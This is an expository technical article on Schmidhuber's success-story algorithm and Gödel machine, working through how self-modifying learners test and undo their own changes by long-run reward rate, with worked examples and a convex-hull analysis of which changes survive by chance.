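# Evaluating self-modifications by long-run reward: the success-story algorithm and the Gödel machine

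## Two ways to judge a program that changes itself

A self-modifying learning program can change its own code while it runs, including the code that makes the changes. It needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep, because a bad change can damage the code that would have repaired it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two such rules, partly with colleagues. The success-story algorithm allows a change and later undoes it if reward has not come in faster since. The Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, rewrites its code only after proving that the particular rewrite is useful.

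*On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) set out the try-and-undo idea in a technical report dated November 1994 and revised in January 1995. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) and *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph, 1997) presented it under its current name, the success-story algorithm. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) introduced the proof-based idea, and the fifth version of that report is dated December 2006.

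### Policies that contain their own learning rule

Suppose a learner can pull either of two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 on one pull in ten, and the right lever gives the same reward on one pull in two, but the learner starts without this information. It has only a list of probabilities for its next action: 0.4 for pulling left, 0.4 for pulling right, and 0.2 for an action called *adjust*. Adjust picks an entry in the list at random, raises it, and scales the others down so that the probabilities still sum to 1.

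Schmidhuber and colleagues define a policy as the modifiable components of a learner, so the list is this learner's policy. They define a learning algorithm as any algorithm that modifies the policy. The probability of choosing adjust is also in the list, and adjust may pick its own entry. If it raises that entry from 0.2 to 0.3, the learner will change itself more often from then on. A policy that includes modifiable parts of the learning algorithm is a self-modifying policy. If the programmer had instead made adjust a fixed routine that runs after every hundredth pull, the learner would still have a policy and a learning algorithm, but it could never change how it learns.

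The program in the 1994 report is a much larger version of the same thing. Its policy is a table of probabilities over the instructions of a small programming language. Two of the instructions raise or lower entries in the table, which also contains the probabilities of choosing those two instructions. Schmidhuber classifies the Gödel machine's policy as self-modifying too. The machine can modify its whole initial program, including the routine that looks for proofs.

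To compare one stretch of a learner's life with another, both the 1994 report and the 1997 papers use reward per unit of time. Write $R(t)$ for all the reward the learner has collected from time 0 up to time $t$. The reward rate between an earlier time $t'$ and $t$ is then

$$\frac{R(t)-R(t')}{t-t'}.$$

A learner that has collected a total reward of 60 by step 300 and 150 by step 600 has a reward rate of 0.2 over the first 300 steps, 0.3 over the next 300 and 0.25 overall. The rate is reward divided by all the time that passes, including the time the learner spends on learning. Schmidhuber and colleagues give the example of a learner that stops to run a Bayesian analysis of past events. The time the analysis takes is part of the total, so the reward rate accounts for it without a separate calculation.

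For a learner with a fixed lifetime $T$, raising this rate over the rest of life is the same as raising total reward, because the final total is $R(t)$, which can no longer change, plus the remaining time $T-t$ multiplied by the rate over that time. The formula doesn't specify $t'$, the time from which to measure the "current" rate. If the levers give rewards at random, it isn't obvious how far back to look, and much of the design of the success-story algorithm goes into choosing that starting point.

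### Why ordinary testing fails

The usual way to test whether a change to a program helps is to run the old and new versions many times from the same starting conditions and compare their average results. Schmidhuber rules this out in the 1994 report because "life is one-way". The learner lives once, from time 0 to time $T$, and can't return to an earlier time. It can restore an old policy, but this doesn't undo what it did to the world in the meantime.

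In the two-lever example, the expected reward per step under the starting policy is $0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.24$. Suppose the adjust action raises its own probability to 0.3, which leaves 0.35 for each lever. Expected reward falls to 0.21, because the learner spends more time adjusting and less time pulling levers. Telling 0.24 from 0.21 by sampling, with a gap of two standard errors, takes roughly 1,500 steps with each version, so a life of 10,000 steps has room for only about three such comparisons.

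Worse, the comparison would lead to the wrong decision. With some luck, adjusting more often might later bring the learner to a policy of 0.05 for left, 0.8 for right and 0.15 for adjust, which earns 0.405 per step. The early change earned nothing itself but made the later ones more likely. A test of only its immediate effect would reject it. If the test runs long enough to include the later gains, the measurement mixes the early change's effect with that of every later change.

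In the lever example, a payout comes right after a pull, but in general rewards may come long after the actions that led to them. Because the learner does not know the delay, it does not know how long to wait before judging a change. Schmidhuber and colleagues accept that no good evaluation time can be fixed in advance, and let the policy itself influence when evaluations happen.

They also point out that the standard theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about acting for reward, gives little help here. Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, is proven to converge on the best behaviour, but the proof requires infinitely many samples and usually a Markovian environment, meaning one where the current input contains everything about the past that matters for the future. A learner with one finite life cannot collect infinitely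 many samples and has no guarantee that its environment is Markovian. Such methods also leave learning time out of what they optimise.

The learner is left with one measurement per change, the reward per time since it made that change. Schmidhuber concedes in the 1994 report that this is weak evidence, because the learner will never have a proof that a particular change caused an improvement. A useless or even harmful change can survive for a while if better changes made after it outweigh it. If rewards drop, the learner also can't tell whether the task changed or whether the drop is a late effect of something it did itself. In a footnote, he adds that you might be punished tomorrow for having scratched your ear ten years ago, and that nothing rules this out except that the world hasn't seemed to work that way so far.

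A programmer who can copy the learner and restart its surroundings from a saved state avoids most of these difficulties and can run the tests directly. The single-life problem applies to learners that must improve while already at work in a world that nobody can rewind. Resetting only part of the world does not remove the problem. In the 1997 maze experiments, the agent returns to its starting square before each new attempt, but the clock keeps running, so every failed attempt lowers the reward rate.

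### Try and undo, or prove first

The success-story algorithm uses the single measurement to decide whether a change stays. Before the policy changes, the learner stores the old values. At certain later moments it compares reward rates, and if the rate since a change is no higher than the rate from an earlier reference point, it restores the old values. *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) emphasizes that the learner remains ready to undo any change from any earlier point in its life, so a change that survives one evaluation can still be undone at a later one. The rule needs no model of the world, but the learner has to try bad changes to find out that they are bad.

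The Gödel machine runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a search for proofs about its own future. When the search finds a proof that a specific rewrite will bring more expected reward than carrying on without it, the machine carries out the rewrite. Schmidhuber motivates this design with the single-life problem. Measuring what a behaviour is worth over a whole life would in principle require living that life, so a learner could test only one program. A proof can establish the result of such a test without running it, and a finished proof is quick to check. In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, Schmidhuber (2020) attributes the move to the Gödel machine to a weakness in the earlier success-story algorithm, which justified changes by accumulating statistical evidence but did not guarantee that they were the best ones available.

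### Axioms and proofs

The word "proof" has its strict logical meaning here. A formal system has axioms, which are statements it takes as given, and inference rules, which are fixed patterns for getting new statements from old ones. For example, the rule modus ponens yields "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A proof is a list of statements in which each one is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A simple program can check a proof, because checking takes only pattern matching.

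The axioms of a Gödel machine describe what each hardware instruction does, the machine's own initial program, the rewards and costs, the goal, and any assumptions its designers make about the environment. They also include arithmetic and probability theory. The environment need not be predictable, because the proofs can be about expected reward.

Suppose the lever learner's axioms include the reward probabilities, 0.5 for the right lever and 0.1 for the left. Moving 0.1 of probability from left to right then adds $0.1 \times (0.5-0.1) = 0.04$ to the expected reward of each step, or about 200 over the remaining 5,000 steps if the policy otherwise stays the same. If another axiom limits the rewrite to 10 steps, in which the learner could have earned an expected reward of at most 5, the learner can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without pulling a lever.

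Everything now depends on whether the axioms are consistent and whether they are sound. Axioms are *consistent* if they never prove both a statement and its negation. This is a minimum requirement, because in ordinary logic a contradiction makes every statement provable, including "this rewrite is useful" for any rewrite. Axioms are *sound* if they prove only what is true of the actual machine and world. Sound axioms are always consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

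The reverse does not hold. If the two numbers are swapped, so that the axioms give the left lever 0.5 and the right lever 0.1, the new axioms are exactly as consistent as the old ones. The same proof goes through with the names exchanged, and the learner rewrites itself to pull the worse lever. Experience might not produce a contradiction either, because, as Schmidhuber remarks, a prediction with probability below 1 does not necessarily cause one when observations fail to match it. He means this as an advantage of probabilistic axioms, and it is one for consistency, but it also means that a long run of empty pulls on the left lever would count only as bad luck under the axioms.

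Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, with axioms a program can list, cannot prove some true statements. Some of these may be statements that a particular rewrite would help. Even with sound axioms, a Gödel machine has to pass up such rewrites, however good they are, as Schmidhuber acknowledges.

### Levin search

Both lines of work need a way to search for a program that does a given job without knowing in advance how long it will run. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method that divides the available time among all candidates, so that one that never stops cannot block the rest. Each candidate's share is proportional to its prior probability, which the searcher assigns before trying any of them. A common choice is to build programs from $K$ equally likely instructions, so that a program of length $l$ has probability $K^{-l}$ and shorter programs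 get more time.

The search goes in phases, each with twice the time budget of the last. Say there are only two programs, A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. A runs forever without result, while B solves the problem in 10 steps. Starting from a budget of 4 steps, the phases look like this:

| Budget of the phase | Steps for A | Steps for B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | nothing |
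| 8 | 6 | 2 | nothing |
| 16 | 12 | 4 | nothing |
| 32 | 24 | 8 | nothing |
| 64 | 48 | 16 | B finishes after 10 steps |

Each phase restarts both programs. The search takes 60 steps in the first four phases, then 48 on A and 10 on B in the fifth, for a total of 118 steps to find a 10-step solution. If A had been the program that works in 10 steps, the search would have found it in the third phase, after 22 steps in total.

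In general, a program with probability $P$ that needs $t$ steps gets enough time once the budget reaches $t/P$. Because budgets double, the phase that succeeds has a budget of at most $2t/P$, and all phases together take less than twice that, so the total stays below $4t/P$. The factor $4/P$ does not depend on the size of the problem. Levin search can therefore be said to have the best possible order of running time for a broad class of problems, but this claim is weaker than it sounds because $P$ can be extremely small, which makes the factor very large. Schmidhuber puts the typical slowdown at far more than $10^{1000}$.

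Levin search also assumes that one can quickly tell whether a candidate has succeeded. This holds in the 1997 maze experiments, where the agent either reaches the goal or does not. Schmidhuber and colleagues use Levin search there, but they also have each success raise the probabilities of the instructions in the winning program. The success-story algorithm then decides which of those increases to keep. Levin search cannot be used to judge candidates by their total lifetime reward, because testing the first one would take up the agent's whole life. The Gödel machine avoids this problem by searching among programs that write proofs, since it can quickly check whether one of these has succeeded.

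## How the success-story algorithm tests and undoes changes

The success-story algorithm (SSA) measures reward rates from the times of its earlier checks. When a check of the policy ends, SSA stores a tag, which consists of the current time and the total reward collected so far. At the next check, SSA compares the reward rate since the newest tag with the rate since the tag before it. It keeps the tags on a stack, a list that can grow or shrink only at one end, the top. The stack also holds copies of the policy entries that later changes overwrote, so SSA can use a tag to return the policy to an earlier state.

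### The basic cycle

As Schmidhuber and colleagues set it out in 1997, the learner's life repeats four steps:

1. The learner takes actions from its policy until either an evaluation condition becomes true or it selects an action that would change the policy.
2. If the evaluation condition is true, the learner calls SSA.
3. If the selected action would change the policy, the learner copies the entries it is about to overwrite onto the stack and then executes the action.
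4. If its life is over, the learner stops. Otherwise it goes back to step 1.

The lever learner, for instance, would save its list of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 before its first adjustment. The evaluation condition can be anything that becomes true from time to time, such as the passing of a fixed number of steps or the arrival of a reward. *A general method for incremental self-improvement and multiagent learning* (1999) calls the moments when the condition becomes true checkpoints. The learner's life does not have to be divided into trials for it to have checkpoints.

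Inside a call, SSA works on the two newest tags. Write $t$ for the present, $t'$ for the time in the top tag and $t''$ for the time in the tag below it. If there is no tag below, SSA uses time 0 and reward 0 instead. It then tests whether

$$\frac{R(t)-R(t')}{t-t'} > \frac{R(t)-R(t'')}{t-t''}.$$

If the inequality holds, SSA pushes a new tag $(t, R(t))$ onto the stack and the call ends. If it fails, SSA removes the saved entries above the top tag and writes them back into the policy, newest first, so that an entry the learner changed more than once ends up with its oldest saved value. It then removes the top tag, reads the clock again and repeats the test on the remaining tags. If no tags remain, it pushes one for the current time and stops. After the call, the reward rate measured from each surviving tag up to now rises from the oldest tag to the newest, which is the success-story criterion.

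The longer stretch in the inequality contains the shorter one, so its reward rate is an average of the rate after the top tag and the rate between the two tags. The inequality therefore holds exactly when reward came in faster after the top tag than between the two tags.

SSA tests all the changes made between two calls as one block, and it keeps or undoes them together, whether there was one change or several hundred. In the 1997 version, SSA never tests changes the learner makes before its first SSA call, because their saved entries lie at the bottom of the stack with no tag under them. In the 1994 version, each saved entry carries its own time and reward total, so even the first change can be undone. That version also runs the test after every instruction, except while a series of self-modifications is still under way.

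### Four calls worked through

Suppose a learner has collected a total reward of 10 by time 100, 30 by time 200, 36 by time 300 and 40 by time 400. It calls SSA at each of these times and makes policy changes A, B and C, in that order, one right after each of the first three calls. For now, this example ignores the time SSA itself takes.

| Call | Rate since the top tag | Rate since the tag below | What SSA does | Tags afterwards |
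|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no tag yet | – | stores the first tag | 100 |
| 200 | 20/100 = 0.20 | 30/200 = 0.15 | keeps A | 100, 200 |
| 300, first test | 6/100 = 0.06 | 26/200 = 0.13 | undoes B | 100 |
| 300, second test | 26/200 = 0.13 | 36/300 = 0.12 | keeps A | 100, 300 |
| 400, first test | 4/100 = 0.04 | 30/300 = 0.10 | undoes C | 100 |
| 400, second test | 30/300 = 0.10 | 40/400 = 0.10 | undoes A | none |
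| 400, end of call | no tag left | – | stores a new tag | 400 |

At time 300, SSA continues the call after undoing B. Removing B's tag puts the tag from time 100 back on top, so SSA has to test A again. A passes narrowly. At time 400, SSA undoes C and tests A once more, but now the two rates are equal. The inequality is strict, so a tie fails the test and SSA undoes A too. This restores the policy the learner had at time 100, before any of the three changes.

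Undoing A may seem harsh, because reward averaged 0.10 per step before A and 0.20 in the 100 steps when A was the only change in force, which suggests that A doubled the rate. A lost this lead when the rate fell over the next 100 steps, under A and B, and fell further over the 100 after that, under A and C. SSA evaluates A only by the reward rate since time 100, which includes all the later steps. B may have done lasting damage to the learner's surroundings, or the task may have become harder at time 200 for unrelated reasons. A may also have caused the decline itself by using something up, in which case SSA was right to undo it. SSA treats these cases the same way because they produce the same four reward totals.

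A also gets credit for reward earned after B in the same way. If the total at time 300 had been 70 instead of 36, B would have passed with a rate of 0.40 against 0.30. The rate since A would have risen from 0.20 to 0.30, although A itself had not changed. The algorithm is designed this way because an early change such as the lever learner's extra adjusting would otherwise have little chance of surviving.

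SSA undoes changes from the top of the stack down, so it can't remove A and leave C in place, because C's saved entries lie above A's. When a learner that has mastered one task meets a different one and its reward rate falls, SSA undoes the newest changes first and stops once the rates are in order again. Schmidhuber argues in the 1994 report that what remains should be useful for both tasks, and that SSA will undo everything only if the strategies for the first task are of no use for the second. His argument holds only if the useful changes lie below the harmful ones. If a harmful change lies near the bottom, SSA has to undo every later change, good or bad, to remove it.

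The calculation above ignored the time SSA itself takes. In the 1994 experiments, restoring one saved probability distribution took one time step, the same as selecting an instruction. SSA reads the clock again before each test, so the time it spends on one undo counts in the next comparison. Suppose restoring the policy from before B had taken 60 steps. SSA would then have tested A at time 360, with rates of 26/260 and 36/360. Both equal 0.10, so SSA would have undone A in the same call. One undo can lead to another in this way until the stack is empty.

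### What an undo leaves in place

When SSA undoes a change, it restores only the policy's old values. It does not reset the clock or the total reward. B's 100 low-reward steps therefore still count in A's record after SSA undoes B. After time 400, the next change must beat a baseline of 0.10, which includes the time spent under all three failed changes.

SSA also does not restore the environment when it undoes a policy change. Schmidhuber accepts this limit and describes SSA as an attempt to control a complex world by controlling a small part of it, the entries of the policy. He suggests that the learner may learn ways to reverse some of its effects on the environment, and SSA would keep these methods if they improved long-run reward.

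SSA also doesn't restore the learner's internal state, which is everything the learner holds outside the policy, such as its current inputs and memory. In one of the 1994 experiments, almost all the memory cells held integers quite different from their starting values after 10 million steps. A policy that reads its memory before acting may behave differently when SSA restores it, because it now reads numbers that a discarded policy wrote. So the policy that earned 0.20 per step may not earn 0.20 again.

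Storage also limits what SSA can undo. The stack must keep each saved entry for as long as SSA might need it, possibly for the rest of the learner's life. Schmidhuber expected few changes to survive and the stack to stay small. He proposed overwriting the oldest entries if the learner runs out of room. SSA could then no longer reverse the oldest changes directly, but the learner could still alter the same parts of the policy with new ones.

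### How the policy changes itself

SSA only determines which changes stay. In one of the two 1997 implementations, the policy itself produces them. The policy consists of numbered program cells, each holding a probability distribution over a small set of integers (0 to 6 in the version with seven instructions). A pointer moves along the cells. At each stop, the learner draws an integer from that cell's distribution and reads it as an instruction. It then draws the instruction's parameters from the cells that follow, executes the instruction and moves the pointer on.

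Most instructions do ordinary work such as adding two numbers in memory. Only *IncProb* changes the policy. It takes three parameters. The first two together select a program cell, and the third selects an integer. IncProb raises the probability of that integer in that cell by 15 percent, then rescales the cell's distribution to sum to 1.

With seven instructions, the cell number is seven times the first parameter plus the second. IncProb with parameters 2, 1 and 5 therefore acts on cell 15 and makes the integer 5 more likely there. At the start of the learner's life all seven integers are equally likely, so the probability of 5 rises from 0.143 to 0.161. Since 5 is the code for IncProb, the learner is now more likely to modify itself when the pointer stops at cell 15 for its next instruction. The three parameters also came from distributions in the policy, which other calls of IncProb can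 alter. The learner can therefore change where it makes changes as well as how often, and it needs no separate program for "learning to learn".

### How the policy times its own tests

A second special instruction, *EndSelfMod*, ends a series of changes. It temporarily disables IncProb and starts a countdown, which drops by one whenever a non-zero reward arrives. When the countdown reaches zero, the learner calls SSA. The parameter of EndSelfMod sets the length of the countdown, and the learner draws this parameter from its policy like any other. The policy therefore influences how many changes go into one block and how long they run before SSA evaluates them. In their function-learning experiment, however, Schmidhuber and colleagues fixed the countdown at five rewards.

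In the 1994 report, Schmidhuber gives another reason, besides the unknown delay of rewards, for letting the learner postpone a test. Two changes may help together even though each does harm alone, so the learner should be able to make both before the test.

In the lever learner's case, whether a change survives can depend on when SSA is called. The learner's first change lowered expected reward from 0.24 to 0.21 per step but could lead to a policy that earned 0.405. Suppose the better policy arrives 300 steps after the first change, with no SSA call in between. By then the learner has earned 9 units less reward than it would have under the old policy, and it makes up 0.165 per step from then on. Ignoring chance fluctuations, a call in the first 354 steps after the first change would undo it, and a later call would keep it.

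A policy that controls the timing of its evaluation can also delay it for a time, as the 1997 paper acknowledges. In the procedure as printed, a second EndSelfMod during the wait resets the countdown, so a policy that executes the instruction often enough could postpone its test repeatedly. The countdown also moves only when rewards or penalties arrive, so a change that cut off all reward would also stop the calls to SSA and keep IncProb blocked in the meantime. The time spent waiting counts against the learner in the reward rate at the next call, but only if there is a next call.

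This is one reason the probabilities have a floor. IncProb can't push any instruction's probability below 0.001, so even if a policy makes EndSelfMod as unlikely as possible, the learner will execute it after about 1,000 draws on average. The floor also ensures that the learner can still draw IncProb, and it leaves a small chance of finding a rewarded action, if one still exists, when the learner's usual behaviour earns nothing.

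The floor also keeps the learner's behavior partly random. With seven instructions, no integer can have a probability above $1 - 6 \times 0.001 = 0.994$. A sequence of five instructions with three parameters each takes 20 draws, and the chance that all 20 give the most probable integer is at most $0.994^{20}$, or about 0.89. Even a learner that has found the best possible program will therefore deviate from it in at least about one run in nine.

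In a 2011 summary, Schmidhuber claims that the learner automatically learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable. This claim goes further than the mechanism alone supports, because nothing in SSA measures reliability. If policies that wait longer before a test later collect reward faster, SSA will tend to keep the changes that produced the longer waits. Whether this happens depends on the environment and on which changes the learner tries.

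### Other learning methods as actions

IncProb is a very small learning step, but the basic cycle works just as well with large ones. The learner only has to execute the learning method as an action, so that its running time counts, and save the affected parts of the policy before the method overwrites them.

In the other 1997 implementation, the learner modifies itself only by making the winning program's instructions more probable after a Levin search. When a search ends, the learner calls SSA, saves the columns of its probability table that it will change, and then makes the adjustment. With nine instructions and a learning rate of 0.2, the probability of the successful instruction in a given position rises from 0.111 to 0.289, and the probability of each of the others falls to 0.089. If the next tasks need very different programs, the searches take longer and the reward rate drops, and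 SSA can then restore the old probabilities.

Schmidhuber and colleagues plugged Q-learning into SSA in the same way. They think this makes sense when the environment may violate the assumptions behind Q-learning's convergence proof. SSA can undo updates that were not followed by a higher rate of reward, though it can't make the proof apply.

*Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (2019) extends the idea to neural networks. Its learner moves through mazes, and a small network helps it choose its next move. Some of its instructions edit this network by changing a connection weight, adding a node or adding a connection. The learner records each edit on the stack, and SSA can undo it along with changes to the instruction probabilities.

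A second version contains a larger network trained by deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of actions. One instruction trains this network on stored experiences. The learner does not save the old weights first because, according to the paper, training already includes an immediate evaluation. But that evaluation measures how well the network predicts rewards, whereas SSA measures how fast the learner collects them over its life, and better predictions do not always speed up collection. If training does harm, SSA may undo the changes that made the learner train so often, but it cannot restore the old weights.

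The 2019 experiments also measure time only in actions, not computation. This makes comparison with standard methods easier, but the time the learner spends training its network no longer lowers its measured reward rate. On the harder mazes, runs of the version with deep Q-learning took 20 to 25 days of computing, compared with 20 to 60 hours for most runs of the simpler self-modifying learners. Under the 1997 definition of time, SSA would have included the extra computing time when calculating the learner's reward rate.

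## What the success-story criterion guarantees, and when it guarantees nothing

When a call of SSA ends at time $t$, the stack holds tags from earlier times $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_V$, and SSA is about to add a new one. Schmidhuber and colleagues write the success-story criterion (SSC) for this moment as a chain of inequalities:

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_V)}{t-t_V}.$$

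The first term in the chain is the reward rate over the learner's whole life so far. Each later term covers a shorter and more recent stretch, and the last one covers only the time since the newest tag. If no old tag is left, the chain has a single term and the criterion holds automatically.

### Why comparing two tags is enough

SSA compares only the two newest tags in the chain and stops once they pass. Schmidhuber and colleagues say it is easy to show that the rest of the chain then holds too, and refer to earlier reports for the details. The proof also shows that the guarantee depends on very little.

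Write $m_i$ for the reward rate between tag $i-1$ and tag $i$, counting time 0 as tag 0:

$$m_i = \frac{R(t_i)-R(t_{i-1})}{t_i-t_{i-1}}.$$

After every SSA call, the reward rates between successive tags increase from the bottom of the stack to the top. This is trivially true after the first call, when there is only one tag. At any later call, the test passes exactly when reward came in faster after the top tag than between the top two. If it passes, the new tag adds a rate larger than the one before it, and the older rates stay the same because they cover past intervals. If the test fails, SSA removes the top tag, which leaves the remaining rates in order, and tests again.

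The chain follows from this order. For every $i$, the reward rate from tag $i$ up to now is an average of the rates over the later stretches, weighted by their lengths. Each of those rates is larger than $m_i$, so their average is too. The rate from tag $i-1$ up to now also includes the stretch with rate $m_i$, so it is lower than the rate from tag $i$.

The proof relies on the ordering that earlier SSA calls established. Suppose three stretches of equal length have reward rates of 5, 0 and 1, with a tag at each boundary between them. The newest tag would pass because the reward rate since that tag is 1, compared with 0.5 since the older tag, even though the rate over the whole life is 2. SSA never produces such a stack, because it would have removed the older tag at the previous call.

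SSA is also slightly stricter than SSC. Rates of 1, 0 and 9 satisfy the chain because the averages up to now are 3.3, 4.5 and 9, but SSA would have removed the older tag here too.

### The surviving tags as corners of a curve

The same argument has a geometric form. Suppose we plot total reward against time, with a dot at the origin and one at each SSA call. The reward rate between two calls is the slope of the line between their dots. A string held at the origin and the latest dot, and pulled tight from underneath so that no dot lies below it, traces the lower convex hull of the dots. The surviving tags are the corners of this hull.

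The straight lines connecting the surviving tags have slopes that increase from left to right, so the path they form bends upward at every tag. SSA removes a tag when the reward rate after it is no higher than the rate before it, which means that its dot lies on or above the straight line from the previous tag on the stack to the present. Removing a tag never raises the path, so the dots of tags removed earlier also stay on or above it. Since the path bends only upward, has its corners at dots and has no dot below it, it is the lower convex hull of the dots.

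In the example with four calls, the hull is a straight line from the origin to the last dot, so no change survived. The picture ignores the time SSA itself takes, and it is exact only for the 1997 version, in which every call stores a tag. The 1994 version tests after almost every instruction but stores nothing new unless the policy changes. A short period of low reward can therefore remove a change that would survive according to the hull.

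### A guarantee about the past

The proof assumes nothing about the environment, so Schmidhuber and colleagues can say that SSC needs no Markov assumption. But the proof would also hold if $R(t)$ were the total rainfall at a weather station and the "policy changes" were entries in somebody's diary, so it can't show that policy changes caused any increase in reward.

The criterion doesn't even guarantee that the learner is currently doing better than before. Suppose a learner earns 0.1 per step for 1,000 steps, then 0.5 for the next 1,000 and 0.3 for the 1,000 after that, with a call to SSA after each stretch. At the last call, SSA removes the tag at step 2,000 and keeps the one at step 1,000. The criterion then holds because the average reward per step is 0.3 since the start and 0.4 since step 1,000, although reward has just slowed down. The criterion can also hold when the rates are negative,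 as when a learner's losses shrink from 0.5 to 0.3 per step.

Schmidhuber and colleagues concede that in general environments no method can guarantee more reward in every fixed interval or find the best policy, and that they can say nothing useful about the speed of improvement. They reply that many less general methods also lack such results, and that Q-learning is not guaranteed to converge in finite time.

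The comparison is fair, but the two guarantees differ in kind. Q-learning's theorem is about future behaviour, under conditions that a real learner may not meet. SSC holds everywhere because it only restates the reward totals. The point about finite time is also out of date, since researchers have proved finite-time error bounds for Q-learning in Markovian environments since 1997.

SSA supports conclusions about the future only under what Schmidhuber and colleagues call its generalization assumption: changes that have survived every call so far will remain useful until the next one. This assumption rests on one measurement per change, and it can fail. Schmidhuber notes in the 1994 report that one can always construct "cruel" environments in which past experience is useless for planning. He thinks almost all conceivable environments are like this, because almost all are irregular, and that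 no other learning method would do better in them.

The 1997 paper argues that if some change within the learner's reach would speed up reward in the long run, and no instruction's probability can fall to zero, the learner will keep making and undoing changes until it finds some that last. In this sense, the paper concludes, the learner "cannot help getting better".

I would not lean on this argument for any particular learner.

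The argument sets no limit on how long the search takes. With seven equally likely instructions, an improvement that needs five particular IncProb calls in a row takes 20 draws, and the chance of getting all 20 right is about 1 in $8 \times 10^{16}$. The learner in the 1997 function-learning experiment ran for only about $10^9$ instructions.

A real improvement becomes harder to undo the longer it lasts. If the lever learner earned a reward of 0.24 per step before a change and has earned 0.405 per step for 10,000 steps since, it could earn nothing for another 6,874 steps before the change failed its test. Schmidhuber and colleagues expect useful changes to become almost certain to survive in many regular environments. But a change that has stopped being useful is also hard to undo. If the environment shifts so that the change now blocks all reward, SSA needs nearly 6,900 steps to undo it.

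### Empty success stories

Schmidhuber and colleagues describe the surviving changes as a lifelong success story, "in the worst case an empty one". A learner satisfies SSC if it has never changed its policy or has just undone all its changes. They add that SSA makes little sense in "unfriendly" environments, where reward keeps decreasing whatever the learner does, because only the empty story is possible there.

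The hull shows that diminishing returns are enough to cause this. When total reward grows ever more slowly, its curve bends downward, and every dot between the origin and the present lies above the straight line from one to the other. The algorithm then removes every old tag, even if every change helped.

Suppose a learner gathers fruit from a limited number of trees. If it never modified itself, its reward rate would fall from 0.50 to 0.30 and then to 0.18 as the fruit ran out. With its modifications, the rate falls more slowly, from 0.50 to 0.40 and then to 0.32. SSA undoes each of these helpful modifications at its first test because the reward rate is lower after the modification than before it. When the reward rate rises for outside reasons, SSA keeps modifications that did nothing.

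### Survival by luck

If the changes have no effect, the calls are evenly spaced, and the reward in each interval varies only by chance, then counting the changes that survive amounts to counting the corners of the lower hull of a random walk. A theorem gives this number, and Abramson and Pitman (2010), in *Concave Majorants of Random Walks and Related Poisson Processes*, credit it to E. Sparre Andersen, who discovered it in the 1950s.

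The number of straight segments in the hull after $n$ intervals has the same distribution as the number of cycles in a random shuffle of $n$ items, where a cycle is a group of items that only trade places among themselves. Its average is

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}.$$

Abramson and Pitman state the result for the upper hull, and reversing the sign of every reward converts it to the lower hull. *Convex minorants of random walks and Lévy processes* (2011) gives the matching law for the lower hull directly.

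The case of three intervals can be checked by hand. Suppose the rewards are 0, 1 and 5 in random order, with one batch of useless changes after the first interval and another after the second. Both batches survive in the order (0, 1, 5). One survives in each of the orders (0, 5, 1), (1, 0, 5) and (1, 5, 0), and none survive in the two orders that begin with 5. The total is five surviving batches over six equally likely orders, or 5/6 on average. This matches the formula, which gives an average of 11/6 segments, because the number of surviving batches is always one less than the number of segments.

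For $n = 1{,}000$ the hull has about 7.5 segments on average, so six or seven of the 999 useless batches survive. The standard deviation across lives is about 2.4. The average number of survivors grows very slowly, to about 13 after a million calls. The number is rarely zero, because the hull is a single straight line with probability $1/n$. For $n = 1{,}000$, only one life in a thousand ends with an empty success story.

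The theorem assumes that no two groups of intervals have the same average reward. Rewards of 0 or 1 break this assumption, but ties can only lower the count, because SSA's strict test removes tied tags.

In this example, SSA removes more than 99 percent of the useless batches without a model of the world or the threshold for statistical significance that some recent self-improving agents use. But the six or seven batches that survive are also worthless, even though they meet the criterion for a lifelong success story. Their number is also a useful baseline. If a stack holds far more surviving batches than chance would leave, something other than luck raised the reward rate, though not necessarily the changes.

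Long gaps between surviving changes mean little by themselves. According to Abramson and Pitman, a random shuffle contains on average $1/\ell$ cycles of length $\ell$. Summing over lengths above 500 shows that a single segment covers more than half the life in about 69 percent of purely random lives of 1,000 intervals. Someone reading the log might take a long plateau with no surviving change, possibly followed by several in quick succession, for a breakthrough.

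A single test only weakly separates good changes from useless ones. Suppose the lever learner calls SSA every 100 steps and makes a change that raises its expected reward from 0.24 to 0.28 per step. If SSA compares the 100 steps after the change with the 100 before it, the change passes about 71 percent of the time, while a useless change passes about 47 percent of the time. SSA removes most useless changes by testing them repeatedly, but the first test also undoes roughly three in ten of these good changes, which the learner then has to find again.

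Some useless changes become permanent in random environments, although Schmidhuber and colleagues write that SSC cannot justify permanent changes there. Let $c$ be a rate slightly below the learner's true average. In an endless life, total reward minus $ct$, measured at each call, drifts upward without limit, so it has a lowest point. A line of slope $c$ through the dot at that point lies below every other dot, so the dot is a corner of the hull however long the learner lives. If $c$ is close enough to the average, the lowest point almost certainly comes after time 0, and the tag stored there is never removed.

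Bad luck before a change can thus protect it better than good luck afterwards, even if the change is harmful. The lever learner gets 24 rewards on average in its first 100 steps, but in about one life in five it gets 20 or fewer. If it then makes the change that lowers its expected reward to 0.21 per step, the change has to beat a rate of at most 0.20. The change may still fail an early test by chance, but once the average reward since the change has settled near 0.21, it will keep passing.

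### Delaying the test

SSA is not part of the policy, and the learner has no instruction that edits the tags or the reward totals. The learner can only delay a test, and the test then includes the time spent waiting. Schmidhuber argues in the 1994 report that this pushes the learner toward suitable delays in the long run.

SSA discourages delayed tests only indirectly. If a harmful change also causes the delay, SSA undoes both together. But if the tendency to delay came from an earlier batch of changes that survived, it stays in place, and every later harmful change runs just as long before SSA tests it.

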